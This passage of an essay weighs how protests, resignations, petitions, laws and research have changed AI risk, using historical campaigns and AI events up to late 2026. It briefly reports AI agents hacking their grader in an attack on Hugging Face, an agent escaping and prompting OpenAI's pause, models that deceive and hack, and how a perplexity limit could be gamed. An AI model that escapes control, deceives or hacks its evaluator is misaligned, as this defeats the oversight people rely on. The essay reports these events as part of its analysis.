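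Researchers may also never hear of peaceful campaigns that failed early. Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, reproduced the book's results and then examined how much missing cases could change them. Suppose historians recorded 100 nonviolent campaigns, of which 51 succeeded, and missed 50 others that failed early. The true success rate would be 34%. That is still higher than the 26% for armed campaigns, which may also be too high if armed groups that collapsed quickly are missing from the record.

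Activists often cite a rule from the same research, that no government survives if 3.5% of its population takes part in a campaign's peak event. Chenoweth (2024), in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, calls this a tendency, not a law. In Bahrain, more than 6% of the population joined the uprising that began in 2011, and the government crushed it. Yet most successful movements never reached 3.5%. Politics Outdoors' *The 3.5% fallacy* (2025) asks when so many people could protest peacefully at all. A government that can't prevent such a turnout may already be losing power, in which case the turnout is partly a result of its weakness.

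In the United States, 3.5% of the population is about 12 million people. Harvard Kennedy School (2025) estimates that 2 to 4.8 million people, or roughly 0.6 to 1.4%, joined the "No Kings" protests against President Trump in June 2025, which were among the largest in the country's history.

Nonviolent campaigns also succeed less often than they used to. According to Chenoweth, fewer than 34% have succeeded since 2010, down from a high of 65% in the 1990s. Average peak participation fell over the same period from 2.7% of the population to 1.3%. Chenoweth attributes the lower success rate more to this drop in participation, and to movements' heavy reliance on marches instead of strikes, than to cleverer repression. The Nonviolent Action Lab at Harvard's Ash Center says that about 90% of mass movements demanding democracy have failed since 2010.

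These figures don't measure the odds for an AI treaty. A movement to topple a dictator wins when officials stop obeying, but a treaty campaign needs officials in several countries to do something difficult and keep doing it. Earlier efforts to restrain dangerous technologies are closer comparisons.

### The test ban of 1963

The Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 dropped radioactive ash on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and one of its crew died within months. Tens of millions of Japanese people signed petitions against nuclear weapons. In 1958 the American chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists. Volunteers in St. Louis collected baby teeth, in which researchers found increasing amounts of strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests. In November 1961 a new group called Women Strike for Peace organised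 marches in about 60 American cities.

In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. In *Resisting the Bomb* (1997), the historian Lawrence Wittner gives protest much of the credit. President Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, said that Women Strike for Peace, Linus Pauling and the campaign group SANE had done more than officials to move Kennedy towards the treaty.

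Both governments also had their own reasons for signing. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened their leaders, and neither wanted many more countries to acquire the bomb. The treaty restricted them little because it allowed underground tests, and the United States carried out more tests after 1963 than before. Campaigners had wanted to end all testing, but that failed largely because the two sides couldn't agree on how many inspections would be needed to tell small underground explosions from earthquakes.

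The public probably had most influence on which kind of testing stopped, because parents feared fallout, and on whether the Senate approved the treaty. In early August, letters to Congress ran about 15 to 1 against it. At this stage Kennedy was mobilising the public as much as responding to its pressure. He worked with a citizens' committee that the magazine editor Norman Cousins helped to organise, and by September polls showed about 80% of Americans in favour. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

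### The nuclear freeze

In 1980 the American arms researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The proposal was simple enough to put to a public vote, and in 1982 voters in nine of the ten states that considered it approved it. That June, about a million people marched in New York. The House of Representatives passed a weakened, non-binding freeze resolution in 1983, but the Senate rejected one. In 1984 President Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 states against an opponent who supported it.

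The movement failed to win the freeze it demanded from either country. But in 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, which went further than a freeze for those weapons. Historians disagree about why this happened. Wittner credits protesters in America and Europe with pushing Reagan into negotiations and making it politically damaging to walk away. Others point out that Reagan already hated nuclear weapons, and that there was little progress until Gorbachev, who wanted to cut military spending, took power in 1985.

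Reagan had proposed scrapping these missiles in November 1981, when huge crowds in Europe were protesting against new American ones. Some of his officials liked the offer because they expected Moscow to refuse it. It seems reasonable to think that protest helped prompt the proposal, and that a change of leader in Moscow, which no American campaigner controlled, turned it into a treaty. If so, the protesters' effort mattered only because an opportunity came later. That is a good reason to have a proposal ready, but it also means that a campaign can do nearly everything right and still depend on luck.

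### Ozone and the firms that changed sides

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. Many Americans stopped buying the sprays. Some manufacturers switched to other propellants, and the government banned most CFC sprays in 1978. Giving up sprays was the public's clearest contribution, and it was easy because a roll-on deodorant works about as well as a spray.

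CFCs were harder to replace in refrigerators, air conditioning and industrial cleaning, and consumers had little to do with phasing them out there. DuPont, the largest producer, resisted regulation for years, but in 1986 it supported international limits. CFCs provided only about 2% of its revenue, and it was well placed to sell the substitutes. American officials calculated that the benefit of preventing cancers would far exceed the cost of replacing the gases, even if other countries did little. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve production of the main CFCs, and within five years they had agreed to phase them out completely. The agreement restricted trade with countries that did not join, and later provided money for poorer countries to switch. Every member of the United Nations has since joined, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

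Consumers' choices mattered here partly because they showed firms that substitutes would sell. American firms that had already given up CFC sprays also had a reason to want the same rule for their foreign competitors. Without cheap alternatives and a manufacturer willing to change sides, the campaign might not have gone beyond spray cans.

### The march against the Iraq war

On 15 February 2003, roughly six to ten million people in about 60 countries marched against the coming invasion of Iraq. It was probably the largest coordinated protest up to that time, but the invasion began less than five weeks later.

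The American and British governments had largely made up their minds, and most Americans supported them. The protesters had no strike, election or boycott with which to penalize the governments for going ahead. The Tea Party's rallies were about a tenth the size of these protests, but they took place 18 months before an election and left behind groups that worked on the election.

In Turkey, around nine in ten people were against the war, and its opponents came closest there to affecting events. On 1 March the Turkish parliament fell three votes short of allowing American troops to invade from its territory. This deprived the United States of a northern front, but the invasion went ahead by another route. The vote was a real threshold, and public pressure very likely helped to decide it, but crossing it wasn't enough to stop the war.

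### One officer's judgement

Occasionally the outcome may depend on one person who isn't campaigning for anything. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched one nuclear missile, and then four more. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had minutes to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. He reported a false alarm because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he knew the system was new and unreliable. The system had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile launches.

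The popular claim that Petrov saved the world is disputed. He had no authority to launch anything. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that no decision to use nuclear weapons could have rested on a single warning system, and ground radar would have shown no incoming missiles. The story also relies heavily on Petrov's own memories, which became public only in the 1990s. But his superiors would have had very little time. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner weeks before, and some Soviet leaders seriously feared an American first strike, though historians disagree about how close to war those leaders thought they were.

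The value of what Petrov did depends on what another officer would have done in his place. Petrov was an engineer, and he later said that his colleagues were professional soldiers trained to give and obey orders. Suppose there was an even chance that another officer would have reported an attack, and a 2% chance that the leadership would then have launched. Petrov's presence that night would have lowered the risk of nuclear war by one percentage point, which is 200,000 times the average effect of one supporter in the imaginary treaty campaign. Even on a sceptical view, a person in such a position can matter far more than a marcher. But hardly anyone can plan to be in that position, and Petrov could use his judgement only because the system still included a person.

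### How AI differs

Nine years passed between the *Lucky Dragon* incident and the test ban, and thirteen between Molina and Rowland's warning and the Montreal Protocol. Phasing out CFCs in rich countries took almost another decade. If forecasters are right that there are roughly even odds of expert-level AI before 2028, a campaign at the same pace will finish far too late. Public opinion on AI has moved quickly, but negotiation took up most of the time in these earlier cases, and public pressure can start negotiations but can't easily speed them up.

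The commercial stakes are also much larger with AI. Nobody made a profit from testing bombs in the atmosphere, and DuPont could give up CFCs without losing much money. The leading AI companies either have no other business or have invested enormous sums in this one, and their customers include many of the people a campaign would need. A limit that applied only to more powerful systems would affect those customers less, because they could keep the chatbots they already use. It would affect investors much more, because they are paying to develop the more powerful systems.

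Rival states find restraint harder when it limits the advantage they are competing for. The test ban left both sides' arsenals intact and let them keep improving their weapons through underground tests. A halt to frontier AI would stop the competition itself, as the nuclear freeze would have, and governments refused the freeze. Compliance with the test ban was also fairly easy to check, because atmospheric tests scatter debris that other countries can detect. A training run leaves no such debris, but it needs thousands of specialised chips that come from a handful of suppliers, much as most of the world's CFCs came from a few large firms.

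Finally, the earlier campaigners could point to measurable evidence. Parents could read that their children's teeth contained strontium, and satellite images showed a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. AI has already caused some visible harm, such as the break-ins of 2026, but extinction or a permanent loss of control would not build up in small amounts that a laboratory could measure early on. The ozone negotiators also acted partly on a forecast, since scientists hadn't yet proved what caused the hole when governments signed the protocol in 1987. But most experts accepted the chemical theory behind that forecast, while experts on AI still disagree about whether the danger is real.

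## What individuals have changed in AI since 2023

Employees, campaigners and voters have acted without waiting for experts to agree. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful models for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading laboratory stopped. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signers, had registered his own new AI company that same month.

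The letter won attention, which is the easiest result to get. An action achieves more if it leads a company or a politician to make a public commitment, and more still if it leads to a binding rule or makes a company do something it would not otherwise have done. The final step is a change in the odds of a good future. Nobody can observe those odds, so we have to judge them from changes in rules and conduct. Something else may explain any of these results, and the order of events is weak evidence of what caused them.

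### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, left OpenAI in April 2024 because he no longer trusted it to act responsibly as it approached AGI. The company asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it and to keep the promise secret. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he expected to lose about $1.7 million, most of what his family owned.

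In May the journalist Kelsey Piper described the terms in Vox. Within about a week, Altman said he was embarrassed by them, and OpenAI told former employees that it was releasing them from the promise and would not take back their shares. Kokotajlo kept his shares. In July, after critics asked about Anthropic's own agreements, the company said it would not enforce such promises against people who raised safety concerns.

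This is the clearest case of one person helping to change a company's conduct, and it needed no new rule. It helped that Jan Leike had resigned as co-head of OpenAI's alignment team that same week, publicly complaining that the company had put products ahead of safety. Piper had also obtained company documents, and a threat to take back earned pay is hard to defend once people can read it. But someone still had to be free to confirm the story, and most people who knew the terms had given up that freedom by signing them.

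In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked companies to let staff warn the public about serious risks. California gave such employees some legal protection the following year. The public is now more likely to hear about a danger from the people closest to it, but this improves the odds of a good future only if somebody acts on the warning.

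### The staff statement of July 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI research might soon be automated, and that every company and country faced too much competitive pressure to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately setting the pace of AI development, which would presumably include ways to check that rivals were complying. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

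John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement would help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be needed. Suppose three companies would each slow down if the other two did. If none of them knows this about the others, all three keep racing. A public list of names shows each company that the others are worried, and that they know it is worried too. Signing takes little effort and can matter a great deal, but only if the companies would in fact slow down together. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that nobody was willing to stop unilaterally.

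The signers included Amodei, Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, so workers were hardly forcing reluctant employers to act. Anthropic had already called for binding audits of frontier models in June, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. That same month, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* described political institutions as very slow.

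The July statement won attention and showed where many influential people stood, but it committed no company to anything and contained no threat to refuse work. Employees of AI companies have had far more effect when they threatened to leave. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to quit, and he was back within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. The board's attempt at oversight also backfired, since later directors know what happened to the ones who tried it. If a similar share of staff at two or three companies refused to work on self-improving AI without agreed limits, their employers would find it very hard to carry on.

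### Coxon's resignation and the calls to slow down

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. He wrote that both companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he left two months before his stock options would have vested, which makes it harder to dismiss his warning as marketing.

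His former colleagues' reactions may have been as informative as the posts. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). The next day, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

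Four days after the resignation, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. He wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the extra time well. He compared studying alignment on the models of that period to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive and hack, so researchers can learn from them. He thought one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk.

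His plan has three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators the same access as an employee, so they can check its training methods as well as its finished models. Second, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, which they would need their governments' help to do. Third, democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

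Amodei would probably have written much the same essay without Coxon's resignation, though it may have affected the timing and surely enlarged the audience. He gave two other reasons for acting. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents had sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack the program that was grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that was just as misaligned could take over the entire internet. He had also signed the July statement and borrowed its name for his title, and a commitment to admit outside evaluators probably took more than four days to arrange.

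Altman and Musk publicly agreed with Amodei, but President Trump did not. The day after the essay appeared, he blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" and said that "whoever wins with AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). Some of his allies saw the warnings as self-serving (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). They had a point about incentives, since a company in the lead has an interest in keeping its rivals behind. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) observes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed that everyone slow down. The proposal could still reduce the risk. Karpf objects to letting the industry regulate itself, but he also thinks an unregulated race is likely to produce the worst outcomes.

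On 29 September, Trump and six technology executives signed a White House accord under which companies should monitor their models, have an internal team and an outside auditor check the monitoring, and report to an independent committee of the board. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the accord creates no legal requirements and that Trump called it morally binding. The accord also calls for companies to make sure their models don't hack anything unintentionally. This provision reflects the summer's break-ins more clearly than it reflects any campaign.

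By November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a law that would add speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, though he still called a halt infeasible and undesirable. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, then proposed industry-wide limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and better models have lower perplexity.

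On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Under their proposal, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before its models passed each threshold. Constantin reported that the first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models do. On 4 December Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure is easy to game and misses much of what makes a model capable. A company that had reached the limit could leave its model's perplexity unchanged and still make the model more capable through reinforcement learning, the part of training that most worries many safety researchers.

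Within three months, the leading companies had made several public commitments and changed their conduct in small ways, by letting evaluators in and publishing figures they used to keep secret. OpenAI's pause in September was a larger change, but the company says it paused because an agent escaped. No binding limit on the pace of AI followed. The break-ins and the speed of progress explain most of the companies' changes better than any resignation or petition does.

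Even a small share of the credit could matter a lot. Suppose Coxon's posts raised the chance of a binding international limit by 0.1 percentage points, and such a limit would raise the chance of a good future by five points. His posts would then have raised the chance of a good future by 0.005 points, about as much as the rough estimate for a whole career in safety research. Both inputs are guesses, and the first could be negative if the publicity made Trump's supporters more hostile to any limit.

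### What the public wants and how it can say so

The public mostly agrees with the people who want to slow AI down. In the five national polls that Hendrix compared, between 55% and 77% of respondents said that AI was moving too fast or that companies should slow down or stop. Much of that range comes from how the questions were worded. Quinnipiac University got 77% by asking whether companies should stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated", a condition that few people would oppose. CBS News left out that condition and got 55%, with only 12% wanting companies to stop.

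It isn't clear that the events of 2026 changed many minds. Fox News found 59% worried about the pace of AI in January, before the break-ins and Coxon's resignation. The CBS poll, taken the week after Amodei's essay, gave the lowest figure of the five. The polls can't show a trend because each asked a different question, but they do show concern in both parties. Democrats were more worried in every poll that reported the parties separately, though in three of those four, most Republicans also thought AI was moving too fast.

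People have had trouble turning this opinion into votes. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a September poll in which 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Before the midterm elections of 3 November, Democrats attacked the Trump administration's resistance to regulation. But people also vote on prices, immigration and other issues, so an election result alone cannot show that the public has chosen slower AI.

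Donors funded both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state rules on AI, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports regulation. Brockman has since asked for shared limits on superintelligence, but how he and other donors act once the new Congress meets in January will be better evidence of what they want than their essays are.

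Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January unless it passes first. Casar has called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason's "Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI" (November 2026). Some of the companies might support that ban, since Amodei has asked for a limit on recursive self-improvement.

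Protests against AI have been too small or too recent for anyone to measure their effects the way economists measured those of the Tea Party protests. Demonstrators gathered outside OpenAI's developer conference in San Francisco on 29 September, the day the six executives signed the White House accord. A protest is very unlikely to have caused an accord signed the same day, and timing is only slightly better evidence of a protest's effect when a promise follows it by a week or two.

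Local opposition to data centres has had more visible results. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks these disputes, counted about $98 billion worth of American projects that residents helped to block or delay in the second quarter of 2025. Superville and Tang reported that by 2026 politicians in both parties were keeping their distance from such projects. Most of the residents were worried about farmland, water and electricity bills, but they changed what companies did, which few campaigners against superintelligence have done. This probably doesn't slow AI much, because a company that loses one site can usually build in the next county.

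### Laws passed, vetoed and defended

California's experience shows that a few people can accomplish a lot in state politics, though little of it may last. In 2024 State Senator Scott Wiener, with support from three advocacy groups, got a bill called SB 1047 through the legislature. It would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down, and they could have been sued if their carelessness caused a disaster. More than 100 current and former employees of AI companies urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it. Most of the industry opposed it, and Newsom vetoed it that September.

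Newsom also asked a group of experts for advice, and a year later he signed SB 53, a weaker bill from the same senator. Large developers must now publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state, and they may not punish employees who warn of dangers. New York passed a similar law in December 2025. So the campaign that lost in 2024 probably contributed to a binding rule. An alternative explanation is that companies accepted SB 53 because it required little of them. Most of the large ones already published safety plans, and the maximum fine of $1 million per violation is trivial to them. The law's main effect on conduct may be to stop a company from quietly dropping its plan when a rival gets ahead.

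In mid-2025 Congress came close to preventing such laws. A Republican budget bill included a provision that would, for ten years, have penalised states that regulated AI. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. State attorneys general, Republican governors, child-safety groups and musicians had all objected, and many of them had never campaigned about superintelligence. Opposition in the Senate was weaker than the vote suggests. Senator Marsha Blackburn had negotiated a five-year compromise, and once she abandoned it the provision was certain to fail, so senators who liked the idea had no reason to vote for it.

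The Senate vote left states free to regulate AI, and California and New York enacted AI laws within six months. If such a coalition raised the chance of defeating the provision from 50% to 90%, it deserves 40% of the credit for every state law the provision would have prevented. But in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, so the same people who had protected these laws in the Senate had to defend them again.

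None of these laws slows AI down, but they make it more likely that someone outside a company will learn of a problem while there is still time to respond. That probably improves the odds of a good future, though less than supporters hoped in 2024.

### Warnings that helped to start the race

Some efforts to make AI safer have probably made it arrive sooner. Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis, two of DeepMind's founders, met their first major investor, Peter Thiel, through a 2010 conference on superintelligence that Yudkowsky's institute organised. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky, who had long warned that AGI could kill everyone, had done more than anyone else to accelerate it. Altman credited him with interesting many people in AGI, helping DeepMind get funding and being critical to the decision to start OpenAI.

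OpenAI and Anthropic also began partly as responses to the danger their founders saw in an earlier company. Musk and Altman founded OpenAI in 2015 because they did not want Google, which had bought DeepMind, to control the technology. Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021 to develop AI more carefully. In 2022 Anthropic had a chatbot but did not release it, partly for fear of starting a race. The Atlantic later reported that OpenAI had rushed to release ChatGPT that November after hearing that Anthropic was working on a chatbot.

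Donors' and researchers' work also had results they didn't expect. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety, granted OpenAI $30 million, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board hoping to influence it. The same year, Christiano, Leike, Legg, Amodei and two colleagues published a method for training AI on human preferences. This safety research led to the reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) that made ChatGPT pleasant enough for a hundred million people to use. Christiano has argued that others would soon have found some way to make chatbots useful and that the research did more good than harm.

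Nearly everyone involved defends their work by saying that someone else would have done it anyway. In 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be better if someone other than Google did it first. The argument has considerable merit. Google's own researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and computing power was getting cheaper regardless of what anyone at OpenAI believed. Somebody would very probably have built large language models by now or soon afterwards.

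The defence is weaker on timing, because in 2010 few investors would fund a company that said it was trying to build AGI. An early push may have brought everything that followed forward by a few years, and alignment researchers would now like that extra time. The defence is also partly self-fulfilling, since every new competitor gives the next founder another rival to cite. Amodei concedes that being ahead "accelerates the field", but he argues that a careful company can lead others to raise their standards. He asks people who join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

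Suppose four AI developers each have an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, so that the total risk is about 18.5%. Adding a fifth, more careful developer with a 2% chance raises the total to about 20.2%. To leave the world no worse off, the fifth developer must also bring the others down to about 4.5% each. If it brings them down to 4%, the total falls to about 16.8%. If it also speeds up AI development, it has to reduce the others' risk further. Whether Anthropic lowers the total risk therefore depends on whether its rivals behave noticeably better because it exists. Its main evidence is that some of them copied its practices, such as publishing a safety policy, and this account comes mainly from its own chief executive.

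### How the options compare

Refusing has the best-documented successes, and they depend heavily on who refuses. Kokotajlo had information that outsiders lacked, and the 700 employees who threatened to leave OpenAI could have emptied the company. An ordinary applicant who turns down a job mostly makes room for another applicant, unless she tells the company why and others do the same. The effect of a refusal can also fade. Google did not renew a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon after thousands of its employees protested in 2018, but other firms took on the work, and in 2025 Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons.

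Safety research is the most direct way for individuals to change the odds. Researchers have measurably reduced covert misbehaviour in tests and uncovered hidden goals that were deliberately trained into models, and no voter or donor can point to a result that precise. Safety methods risk making products better too, as RLHF did, so researchers do more good by working on problems that companies would neglect, such as checking whether a model is hiding something, than by making models more helpful.

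For someone who wants to change a rule, the most encouraging evidence comes from policy work, especially in the states. A senator and a few small organisations got catastrophic AI risk into California law within two years. That law is weak, which is a reason for modest expectations but could also be a reason to work on the next one. A person who can draft a workable way to verify a limit on AI training would supply what the 1,171 employees asked for and what OpenAI's proposal lacks.

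For people who don't work in AI, the Michigan phone-call experiment is a better guide than the big demonstrations. A state AI bill that hasn't yet divided the parties is a similar target, and in an afternoon a few friends could make as many calls as the experiment needed per legislator. A protest takes longer, and the best reason to go to one is that people who meet there may keep working together afterwards.

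One vote has a tiny chance of deciding an election, but voting is worth the hour it takes when the candidates clearly differ on AI. In 2026 they often didn't, or voters couldn't tell whether they did. Primaries and state legislative races have fewer voters, so anyone who finds a candidate with a definite position on AI can have more influence there than in a presidential election.

The value of a donation depends on the work it funds. A donation can let a talented researcher work full time, and someone with a well-paid job elsewhere may do more by funding two such researchers than by becoming one. It can also help build the technology the donor feared, as the grant to OpenAI may have done. Small donors can at least favor groups that don't sell anything, and ask how a group used its earlier funding before giving it more.
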